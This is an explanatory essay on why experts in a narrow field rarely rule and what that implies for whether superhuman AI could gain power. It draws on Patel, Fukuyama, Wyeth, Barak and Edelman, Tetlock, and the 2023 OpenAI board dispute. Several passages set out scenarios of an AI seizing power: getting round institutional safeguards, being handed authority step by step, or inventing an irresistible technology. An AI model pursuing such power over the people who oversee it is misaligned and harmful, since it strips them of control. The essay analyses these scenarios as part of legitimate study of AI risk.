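# Why experts in a narrow field do not automatically make good rulers, and what this implies for AI

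## What the question asks

People who excel at mathematics or physics rarely govern countries or run large companies, and those who have tried have mixed records. Political philosophers have long asked whether intellectual excellence makes a person fit to rule, and psychologists, economists and historians have since studied parts of the question. It has become a practical question because AI systems now solve mathematical problems that defeated the best mathematicians. If the human record is a good guide to AI, a system could surpass every living mathematician and still have little power. Otherwise, its success in mathematics may be an early sign of abilities that do bring power.

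The clearest example of AI's progress is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros govern the distribution of the prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 20 November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof that day, which he said he had discovered while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check an argument step by step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Quanta, Alpöge's expertise shaped the repeated attempts that led to the proof, though he also wrote that the model left him behind near the end. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet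 fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The other half of the puzzle is less precise. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, writes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, "The physicists are not running the world." The remark alone proves little. Nobody else has run the world either, and great mathematicians are so few that almost none of them would hold office by chance. Suppose the thousand best mathematicians alive had the same chance as any other adult of heading one of the world's roughly 200 governments. With about 5.5 billion adults, the expected number of them in office would be 200 × 1,000 ÷ 5.5 billion, or about 0.00004. Even if their ability made them a thousand times more likely than other adults to hold office, the expected number would be 0.04, and there would probably still be none. Better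 evidence has to come from the abilities of the people who do lead and from the few mathematicians who governed.

The absence of mathematicians from power also has several possible causes, which apply to machines in different ways. Mathematicians may not want office, but a machine might if its makers or training gave it other aims. They may be poor at winning people over, a skill a machine might or might not acquire. Or people may refuse to be directed by mathematicians, in which case they would probably refuse machines too, perhaps more firmly. So far, machines have gained no more power than mathematicians have. Noah Smith, an economist, observes in his newsletter Noahpinion that AI has overtaken the mathematicians while people go on driving to work, scrolling on their phones and collecting a paycheck. This is early evidence, since institutions take years to change around a new technology.

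### Three things "a good ruler" can mean

A "good ruler" can mean three things. It can mean someone skilled at gaining and keeping power, whether or not that benefits others. It can mean someone who uses power well, so that the people they rule are safer, richer or freer than they would otherwise be. It can also mean someone who has a right to power, which depends on justification, not skill.

A small imaginary kingdom has three possible rulers. A general seizes the throne, holds it for thirty years and ruins the country. His only skill is getting and keeping power. The heir has an undisputed claim, but he is a fool in exile who could neither recover the crown nor do any good with it. After the general dies, a faction puts a palace clerk on the throne, though he has no right to it and has not won it himself. He governs admirably for one summer, then loses the throne to the first plot against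 him.

Philosophers have worked hardest on the right to rule. Some, including John Rawls, treat legitimacy as a question of whether a state is justified in coercing its citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that another widely held view treats it as a question about authority, and that a state can be an effective, or *de facto*, authority without being a legitimate one. A separate entry in the encyclopedia divides the right to rule into three parts. A government may be justified in issuing and enforcing orders. It may have the power to create duties, so that telling people to pay a tax gives them a duty to pay it. And it may have a claim to its subjects' obedience, so that they owe that duty to the government in particular. Some theorists consider this last relation a higher form of political community, because rulers and subjects recognise one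 another as free and equal. It is hard to say what such recognition would mean if the ruler were a machine.

Ability alone does not give anyone the right to rule. A surgeon's skill does not entitle her to operate on a patient who has refused, even if the operation would make him much better off. Someone who thinks superior knowledge gives a right to rule therefore needs a moral argument as well as proof of the knowledge, and so would anyone who proposed to put a very able machine in charge.

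### Skill, ability and authority

Much of the confusion about clever rulers comes from the word "intelligence", and narrower terms avoid it. Some people use the word for skill at abstract reasoning and others for success at getting what one wants. In the second sense, as Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the most powerful people are the most intelligent by definition.

*Narrow expertise* is very high skill in one bounded field, such as mathematics or chess, gained through long practice. *General cognitive ability* is what different mental tests measure in common. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of number series or mentally rotating shapes, and an IQ score is the usual estimate of whatever explains this overlap. Great mathematicians often have both, so it is easy to attribute to their expertise what is due to their general ability.

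*Transfer* is the effect of skill learned in one task on performance in another, and it is "far" when the tasks have little in common. A number theorist who takes up algebra can use much of what she already knows, but if she takes up party politics, her mathematical training will help only if there is far transfer. A correlation between skill in two tasks does not establish transfer. If good mathematicians turned out to be good managers, the reason might be that both occupations draw on general cognitive ability, and the years of mathematics might have added nothing to their management skill.

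When a great expert is ordinary at something else, failed transfer is only one possible reason. Smith writes in Noahpinion that talking to Terence Tao, whom he considers the greatest living mathematician, is like talking to a superhuman when the subject is mathematics. He supposes that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man if asked where to get lunch. This is an impression rather than a measurement. To explain it, Smith suggests that thoughtful people may already choose lunch about as well as anyone could, which would leave a genius little room to do better. If governing also leaves little room to do better, a brilliant ruler would look ordinary even if the brilliance transferred perfectly.

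*Political skill* is the ability to win and keep the cooperation of people who have their own aims. *Development and Validation of the Political Skill Inventory* (Ferris, Treadway and colleagues, 2005) reported three investigations, with seven samples, of a questionnaire meant to measure a workplace version of this skill. Scores correlated positively with emotional intelligence and with self-monitoring (the habit of watching and adjusting how one comes across), and they predicted managers' performance ratings in two samples. They did not correlate with general mental ability. So skill at handling people at work, at least as this questionnaire captures it, seems to differ from what IQ tests measure. These results don't rule out that it is a mental ability, because the questionnaire asks people to rate themselves, and self-ratings often agree poorly with tests of what people can do.

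*Strategic skill* is the ability to choose actions whose value depends on distant events and on how others respond. Chess players need it within fixed rules, while a government that imposes a tariff or moves troops needs it where nobody has a list of the possible moves. People can have political skill without strategic skill, or the reverse. A party manager may hold a coalition together for years with no idea where it is going, and a staff officer may draw up an excellent plan that no general will adopt.

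*Authority* is power that exists because others accept a person's or an office's right to direct them. Unlike the skills, it depends on other people, so a president whose term ends at noon loses command of the army but keeps the same abilities. People may also accept a usurper whose claim is worthless, so a ruler can have full authority in this sense without having the right to rule.

### "Enough" and "necessary"

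A superhuman AI is an AI system that is better than the best humans, and the phrase means little until one adds at what. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. Two claims about such systems often travel together:

1. Superhuman skill in science or mathematics would be enough to rule.
2. Superhuman skill of some kind is necessary to rule.

One thing is enough for another if having the first reliably brings the second. It is necessary if the second cannot happen without it. A ticket is necessary for winning the lottery but far from enough. A royal flush is enough to win a hand of poker, but it is not necessary, because players win most hands with much less.

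Suppose that proving theorems doesn't win followers, so a machine with superhuman mathematical ability and nothing else remains a tool. Suppose also that billions of people with their own aims are so hard to direct that only a system better than every human at persuasion or planning could rule them. Then superhuman scientific ability is not enough to rule, but superhuman skill of some kind is necessary. Anyone worried about a machine taking power would have reason to watch systems that are good at persuasion or planning, rather than those that only prove theorems.

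Suppose instead that a machine with superhuman scientific skill could invent weapons or medicines so valuable that it could dictate terms to everyone else. Suppose also that a machine of ordinary human ability could come to rule because voters chose it, or because officials handed it one decision after another until it made them all. Then superhuman scientific skill would be enough to rule, but no superhuman skill would be necessary. Logically, both claims could be true, or both could be false.

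The distinction matters because the human record bears mainly on the "enough" claim. If mathematicians who enter politics do no better than other people, that counts against the "enough" claim. It does not affect the "necessary" claim, because it is not evidence of how much political skill a ruler needs or whether a machine could have it. Patel complains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people tend to conflate AI that seeks power with AI that is superintelligent in science and technology. It is just as easy to make the converse mistake and conclude that, because scientific brilliance does not bring power, no AI will ever hold any.

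The "necessary" claim also has to specify who would rule and what they would rule. It is false for a human ruling a country, because people within the human range of ability already rule every country and company. It is a serious claim about machines, which start without citizenship, legal standing or a long acquaintance with the people they would direct, and might need extraordinary skill to make up for that. It is also a serious claim about ruling the whole world, which no person has ever done.

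### Four views and where they part

Four answers to the puzzle recur:

- Power comes from the authority and trust that allow one person to direct many, and cleverness adds little to it.
- Extra intelligence gains little in long-range decisions, because chance and missing information limit every decision-maker, the cleverest included.
- Political skill is a mental ability, so machines can acquire it and may come to exceed people at it as they have in mathematics.
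- Ruling is not a job for specialists, because it calls for judgement about a society's aims and about its affairs as a whole, which expertise in one field does not supply.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone might think that machines can learn political skill and also that it does little for a ruler whom nobody accepts. Patel, who favors the view based on authority and trust, grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. He disagrees with those who expect machine politicians on two factual questions: whether training a system on tasks like coding produces such skills, and how much the system could achieve with them without an office that people respect.

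The question of whether far transfer happens applies first to humans. If long training in an abstract field made people better at handling other people, the case for keeping specialists out of government would be weaker, and superhuman mathematics would look a little more like a path to power. For machines, the parallel question is whether persuasion, forecasting and management improve along with mathematics or need their own training. Machines could acquire political skill either way, but the timing would differ, because a by-product of other training may appear without warning, while a separately trained skill has to wait until somebody sets out to train it.

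Another disagreement is whether more general cognitive ability always helps a leader, or helps only up to a point beyond which other traits decide how well he leads. The sceptics about long-range decisions have made a claim that we can test against a record of forecasts. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think human performance is already close to the limit set by chance. If machines came to beat the best human forecasters by a wide margin, the prediction would be wrong, and the argument about government that rests on it would be much weaker. If machines only matched them, a ruler who replaced good advisers with a machine would gain little foresight, though he might save a good deal of time and money.

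How people would respond to a machine that gives orders is a separate question, which testing the machine's ability in isolation cannot settle. Those who think power comes from authority expect few people to accept such a machine. Those who think political skill can be learned believe a sufficiently skilled machine could win acceptance much as human politicians do. The number of AI agents that can run at once complicates both positions. Smith points out in Noahpinion that whoever builds more data centres can run more agents in parallel. A machine could therefore resemble an organisation rather than a lone genius among strangers, and organisations of unexceptional people have governed empires.

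Evidence can only partly test the view that ruling is not a job for specialists. The record of experts in office can show whether they misjudge matters outside their field, and whether broader experience would have served them better. But when a government must choose between growth and leisure, or between the interests of living people and those of their grandchildren, a better forecast can show what it would give up with each choice but not who should choose.

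## The view that power comes from authority and trust, not from cleverness

Dwarkesh Patel's argument for this view, published in May 2026, begins with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and wrote that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Since hardly anyone uses "intelligence" that way, he concluded that he had defined power instead.

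Patel then considered a narrower definition, skill at handling abstract concepts and mentally rotating shapes. This avoids the absurd result, but the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate with it even more weakly than with height, though he offers no figures, and checking this would require leaders' test scores. He instead explains that powerful people have the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority.

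Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, have given people the wrong idea of power, because the games' designers set out to isolate strategic reasoning. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar point about chess. Both players start with equal forces, so a small difference in ability can decide the game. In the real world, governments and large companies start with most of the resources. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the Allies build the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Alan Turing helped them read German messages, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept that power, because only a government could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages.

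The Stalin example is weaker than it looks because Stalin achieved most of his goals with a state at his disposal. A fair comparison of ability would give everyone the same resources and measure what each could do with them across many domains, including those where terror doesn't help. Someone who defined intelligence this way would not have to call Stalin the most intelligent person in history, and could still expect intelligence to help people gain power.

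Patel does think that intelligence makes whole societies powerful. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel thinks this is because intelligence also benefits other people: smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel believes this helped it build a global empire. He expects something similar of AI, with automated firms outcompeting everyone else rather than one machine outthinking them.

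The correlation between national wealth and IQ is weaker evidence than Trevithick's story suggests. Rich countries feed and school their children better, which raises test scores, so the correlation probably exists partly because wealth raises IQ. Trevithick's life does show that the people who gain power from an idea can be different from the person who had it.

### Known solutions and closed doors

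If power depends on cooperation, a better plan may change nothing. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave an example in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (January 2026). An engineer from a leading AI company had suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level cognitive abilities, would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good city water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, and unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation. Business owners object to having their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand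 all this and still be unable to overcome it.

He is right that an engineering plan would not be enough, but "no way" is too strong, because some of these obstacles are open to bargaining. A good negotiator might offer the workers retraining, spread the digging over several years and charge the poorest households less. Many cities with working water systems must have dealt with similar objections, so some kinds of ability can help. But the negotiator needs someone with a budget to pay for the concessions, and the gangs may give way only to the police.

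The negotiator lacks what Cole Wyeth, who writes on the theory of AI, calls "keyholder" power, which a person has because other people have arranged the world to respond to that particular person. He argues that much power is of this kind. A rich man can spend his fortune because the bank recognises his signature and passwords, and a cleverer person without them cannot spend it. Holding office works in much the same way, which is why a president loses command of the army when his term ends.

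Wyeth gives intelligence a different role, *privilege escalation*, which is a computer security term for gaining access that nobody meant to give. A hacker does this by finding a flaw in a program, and a swindler might do it by talking a clerk into opening an account. In Wyeth's view, intelligence can bring power, but mostly by getting around safeguards.

Wyeth also suggests that people usually gain power roughly in proportion to the power they already have. If so, a newcomer who starts with a thousandth of a rival's power and grows at the same rate will always have a thousandth of it. If cleverness lets the newcomer grow by 10% a year while the rival grows by 5%, catching up will still take almost 150 years. If the newcomer can double its power every year, it will take about eleven. So a newcomer has to grow extraordinarily fast or get around the institutions that control access to power.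 Wyeth thinks a machine far more intelligent than everyone else could probably make a sudden jump in power, perhaps by inventing a technology that nobody could resist. But he is not sure that any individual has ever made so large and sudden a jump in a world where institutions control access to power.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a dispute at OpenAI set legal power against the support of staff and investors. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), four directors signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, his interim replacement. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, whom Elon Musk, another cofounder, had called the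 "linchpin" of the company's success, as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune.

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. It did not occur to him to check her accounts with several of the people they concerned. He had planned carefully for the vote, but he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

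More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them all to work under Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but the board had not warned it about the dismissal. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about the board's reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI also pressed her to resign, warning that she would otherwise breach her legal duties (Fortune, 2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned.

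The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for his successor. Altman had the support of the staff and the largest investor, and he won, which is what we would expect if Patel is right. Legal power still mattered, because Altman could not return unless the directors agreed. In the early hours of 20 November, Murati was still texting him that they were convinced of their decision. The employees' threat to leave was also credible partly because a very rich company had offered them all jobs.

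It is less clear that trust decided the matter. Murati signed the letter first, though she had supplied much of the material against Altman and had sent him a list of complaints about his management in 2022. Sutskever signed it too, though he had accused Altman in his memo of "a consistent pattern of lying". By 20 November he was saying that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave with Altman, even someone who distrusted him had a reason to want him back. A leader can therefore keep his power because each follower expects the others to follow him.

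The board might have won if it had handled people better. Toner testified that Murati failed to see how much her own support could do to legitimise the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors could have secured Murati's support before they acted, told Microsoft in advance and given the staff their reasons. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The dispute is good evidence that a brilliant scientist can misjudge an organisation he helped to found, but poor evidence that ability makes no difference, because the board seems to have lacked one kind of ability, political skill. Sutskever similarly testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will very probably be good at power, and that the choice will be like choosing between politicians.

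This is only one case, and the witnesses had reputations to defend. Altman denied being dishonest. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

### Do clever people overrate cleverness?

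Some critics think people in AI expect intelligence to bring power because they are intelligent themselves. Fukuyama writes that intelligent people, such as those in Silicon Valley, tend to overestimate the importance of intelligence in life. He describes an old friend, an investor, who has always admired people he calls "very smart", meaning those who are good at mathematics and have made money with their brains.

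Adam Elkus put the charge more harshly in "AI Can't Beat Stupid" (*The New Atlantis*, summer 2023). He thinks clever people tend to believe that intelligence gives them power over others, or should. He suggests that they like stories in which a machine outwits every government by intellect alone because the machine suffers few of the indignities they do. Elkus borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe the world's resistance to plans, and he thinks other people are its greatest source. Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone, and his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the software that managed them into raising prices. Elkus asks why a machine mastermind would face less friction.

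Even if the charge is true, it explains why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is false. A cardiologist may worry about heart disease because she sees it every day, but we would need to check the death rates to know whether she is wrong. The charge could also apply to the other side, since a political scientist who has spent his career studying institutions might overrate them. Wyeth suggests that world leaders, who owe so much to keyholder power, may underestimate what a vastly superhuman intelligence could do without it. He also asks whether his own circle of outsiders and self-taught researchers makes the opposite mistake.

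The charge weakens the case for thinking that intelligence brings power just because many AI researchers believe it. Suppose 90% of them would believe it if it were true, and 80% would believe it even if it were false. Someone who began with even odds and then met a researcher who believed it should raise the probability only to about 53%. Critics would still have to answer the researchers' arguments. Neither Fukuyama nor Elkus offers a survey showing how common the bias is. Elkus's examples of friction are better evidence than his account of what clever people want, though he admits that his objections do not decisively refute the stories of machine takeover.

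### Intelligence as one input among several

Patel's critics can accept nearly everything he says about authority and still reject his conclusion. Intelligence may be one of several things that help people gain power, along with charisma, ambition, wealth and a taste for risk. Someone with an IQ of 70 would have great difficulty becoming president, which suggests that intelligence matters at least up to some level. If several things matter, the person who gains the most power will rarely be the best at any one of them.

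As a rough calculation, suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong. In a population of a million, the most powerful person would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power, but their expected intelligence would be only half as far above average, about 2.4 standard deviations, or an IQ of roughly 136. Some 7,500 people would score higher. So we can infer little about how much intelligence helps from the fact that the cleverest people are not in charge.

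Skill also helps people gain authority. A president's power comes from his office, but he had to win people over to get it, and some people are better at that than others. Trust often follows skill. Patients come to trust a doctor whose diagnoses keep proving right, and investors give more money to a manager who has made them rich. A machine might earn trust in the same way. A company could let it draft payments, then approve small ones, then run the accounts, because it had done each job well. In Wyeth's terms, people would be handing it keys, so it would not need to break in.

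This reply is good, but people often trust a skilled person only in the work where that person has shown skill. The Allied governments relied on Turing to break codes but did not ask him to run the war. Drivers who follow a navigation system at every turn still choose their destination. A machine that people trusted with their accounts would have real influence over them, but to rule them it would also have to persuade them, or the officials they obey, to let it decide what to spend the money on.

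## The view that extra intelligence gains little in long-range decisions

A machine allowed to decide what to spend the money on might still choose little better than a sensible person if the results depend mostly on things nobody can know in advance. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that this is true of most long-range decisions. They expected AI to surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery, but doubted that it would be much better than people at leading.

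### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if other people can evaluate the work as soon as it is finished. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will carry its traffic before anyone builds it, and a programmer's code either passes its tests or fails them. Both goals are short-term in this sense, even if the bridge stands for a century. But when the head of a company or a country chooses a strategy, nobody can assess it with confidence until people have carried it out, which may take years. Sometimes nobody can assess it even then. Their example is Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whose success is still disputed.

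One reader of the essay objected that this gets the occupations wrong. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. Many companies care mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. The reader is right, but most of the argument still holds because it depends on how far ahead a decision reaches, not on the decision-maker's occupation.

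Barak and Edelman claim that better reasoning gives less of an advantage the further ahead one looks, and they compare this to weather forecasting. A few days ahead, a supercomputer's simulation easily beats a simple rule such as assuming the weather won't change. Much further ahead, its forecasts approach the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting works in much the same way, and they expect the same of companies and countries, where the outcome also depends on many people who are each hard to predict.

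Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If an AI adviser recommended selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human chief executive could check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would add something only if it found strategies that no person could check. A chess engine, for example, can sacrifice its queen for reasons that lie in a tree of moves and replies too large for anyone to follow. A board of directors would have to trust a business strategy of that kind blindly, perhaps for years. Barak and Edelman think such strategies would rarely work outside chess, because something unexpected would happen before they produced results. If they are right, a firm gains far more from AI engineers than from an AI chief executive, and the firm with the human in charge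 is at little disadvantage.

They argue that a powerful AI with long-term goals could take over the world only if, in several important fields, no AI without such goals were powerful. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with AIs that do short tasks. As further evidence, they cite Swedish army tests, on which chief executives and politicians scored lower than doctors.

The essay describes what usually happens, but a takeover is a single event. Another reader pointed out that a machine would need to find only one long plan that worked. The general tendency of elaborate plans to fail is therefore only partly reassuring.

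### How small errors grow

The weather comparison depends on how quickly errors grow. Suppose a forecaster measures the present with a small error, *e*, that doubles every period. After *n* periods, the error is *e* × 2ⁿ. The forecast becomes worthless when the error is as large as the range of possible outcomes, *R*, so it lasts for log₂(*R*/*e*) periods.

If the forecaster starts with an error of one part in a million, the forecast lasts about 20 periods, because 20 doublings multiply a number by roughly a million. With an instrument a thousand times better, her error starts at one part in a billion and the forecast lasts about 30 periods. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more periods.

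Heninger (2023) worked out a physical example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the bumper after 12 bounces. At that rate, measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

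How much this limits a ruler depends on how long a period is. If errors in forecasting an economy double every week, ten more periods are ten weeks. If they double every year, ten more periods are ten years, which would be a huge advantage because most governments don't last that long. Barak and Edelman don't estimate a doubling time for business or politics, so the mathematics shows that there is a limit but not where it is.

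Not every error grows, either. A baker who makes too much bread on Monday makes less on Tuesday. Even where errors do grow, AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that we can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting its state at a given moment. Nobody knows whether a river will flood on a particular day ten years from now. But a government deciding how high to build a flood wall needs to know how often floods of each height occur, and better reasoning might well improve that estimate.

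*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes the broader objection that arguments from chaos, when applied to humans, seem to show that people cannot make plans that work, and they plainly can. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos makes intelligence useless, but a weaker one to Barak and Edelman, who claim only that a machine would have little advantage over people with good tools.

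### What political experts could foresee

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades measuring how well people predict political events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. For many questions, the experts gave the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase, or decrease.

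Tetlock checked whether events to which an expert gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and whether the expert gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. The Brier score, a standard measure that reflects both, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

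The experts did little better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, though they beat students who had read only a short briefing. Confident pundits did worst of all, according to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, as Barak and Edelman would expect.

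These results are stronger evidence against narrow expertise than against intelligence. Nearly all the participants were highly educated, and the study compared people who knew more about a subject with people who knew less. It did not test whether a far better reasoner would have done better. Simple rules beat the participants, which suggests that better forecasts were possible.

Tetlock's later work showed that some people can do better. In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions, and Tetlock and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers. A small share of these ordinary people were accurate year after year, and became known as superforecasters. They worked hard and revised their forecasts often. They also tended to start from how often similar events had happened before, and to break large questions into smaller ones.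 Tetlock reported that they scored higher than about 80% of the public on tests of intelligence and knowledge, while the other volunteers scored higher than about 70%. Intelligence probably helped, but the difference is too small to explain most of their success.

The tournaments changed the conclusion about forecasting skill more than the conclusion about how far ahead people can forecast, because most of the questions had an answer within about a year. Tetlock advises forecasters, in a passage Barak and Edelman quote, to focus their effort between "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well enough, and "cloud-like" ones, which defeat even sophisticated models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a later tournament that looked somewhat further ahead. It compared forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters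 and by experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. On 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so specialist knowledge again brought no clear advantage.

### How much room is left

In March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, made the more general conjecture that intelligence itself has an upper bound. By intelligence he means how efficiently someone turns experience into an understanding that works in new situations. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing changes very little. He doesn't claim that people have quite reached the bound. He grants that machines will be faster than people and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from tools.

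Towell replied in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that the ball is round only where evolution tested it. People can keep about seven things in mind at once. Someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook can look up any of them but still cannot consider how all 500 interact. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on the interactions of many parts of a molecule at once. Scientists with supercomputers had struggled with the problem for decades.

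AlphaFold shows that people can fall far short of the best possible performance even with good tools, but it is a poor guide to politics. It learned from more than a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and scientists could check its answers in the laboratory. There have been far fewer comparable wars to learn from.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, take a position similar to Chollet's and use it to predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They use "irreducible error" to mean error that is due to chance and remains however good the forecaster is. Chess has hardly any, so machines could far surpass human players, but geopolitics has a great deal. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

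The word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument about what would refute the predictions. The prediction about persuasion is also narrow. A machine that was brilliant at persuading people to support policies that would benefit them would not count against it, though that talent would be very useful to a politician. The prediction about forecasting is easier to test, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the answer should be clear within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI had already matched superforecasters, but Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questioned the evidence.

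Older research gives some support to the idea of a limit. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the same blog, discusses a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, who compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. The sports model used only which team was at home and how often each team had won. The film model used only how many screens would show the film and how often people had searched for it online. The markets' errors were just 3% smaller than the model's for sports and 6% smaller for films.

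But sports leagues try hard to make their games unpredictable. They cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game if they knew who would win. The essay estimates that the sports markets improved on a 50% guess by only 0.04 points on the Brier score, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, improved on it by 0.13 points, mostly on geopolitical questions. So politics seems more predictable than sport, and a limit found in sport is weak evidence of where the limit in politics lies.

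The essay also estimates how much better a machine could get. Suppose good human forecasters give an event a 50% chance, and it happens. If the best possible machine improved on the best people by as much as the markets improved on the simple models, it would on average have given the event a 54% chance. If the best forecasters fall as far short of perfection as chess grandmasters do, the machine would have given it 62%. These figures come from rough conversions between different scales, which the author calls "napkin math". They make the disagreement more concrete, because 62% is still far from certainty, yet an improvement to just 54% might be very valuable to someone who could use it often.

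### Small advantages and quick reactions

A slight advantage adds up over many decisions, until the opportunities run out. Suppose a machine makes the right choice 52% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Nobody could tell the difference after one decision, but over 1,000 independent decisions of equal importance, the machine has about an 89% chance of getting more right than wrong, and over 10,000 it is almost certain to. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of an AI company claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, more than a person could research in time. But the founder did not think he could repeat those returns, because easy money on Kalshi is limited and other people now have similar systems.

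Governments make thousands of small decisions, such as which tax returns to audit and which hospital to repair first, and a machine with a slight advantage could do a lot of good by making them. They make few decisions about war or constitutions. Over 11 such decisions, a machine that is right 52% of the time would have only about a 55% chance of getting most of them right. The argument from many decisions therefore supports using a machine for administration much more than for statesmanship.

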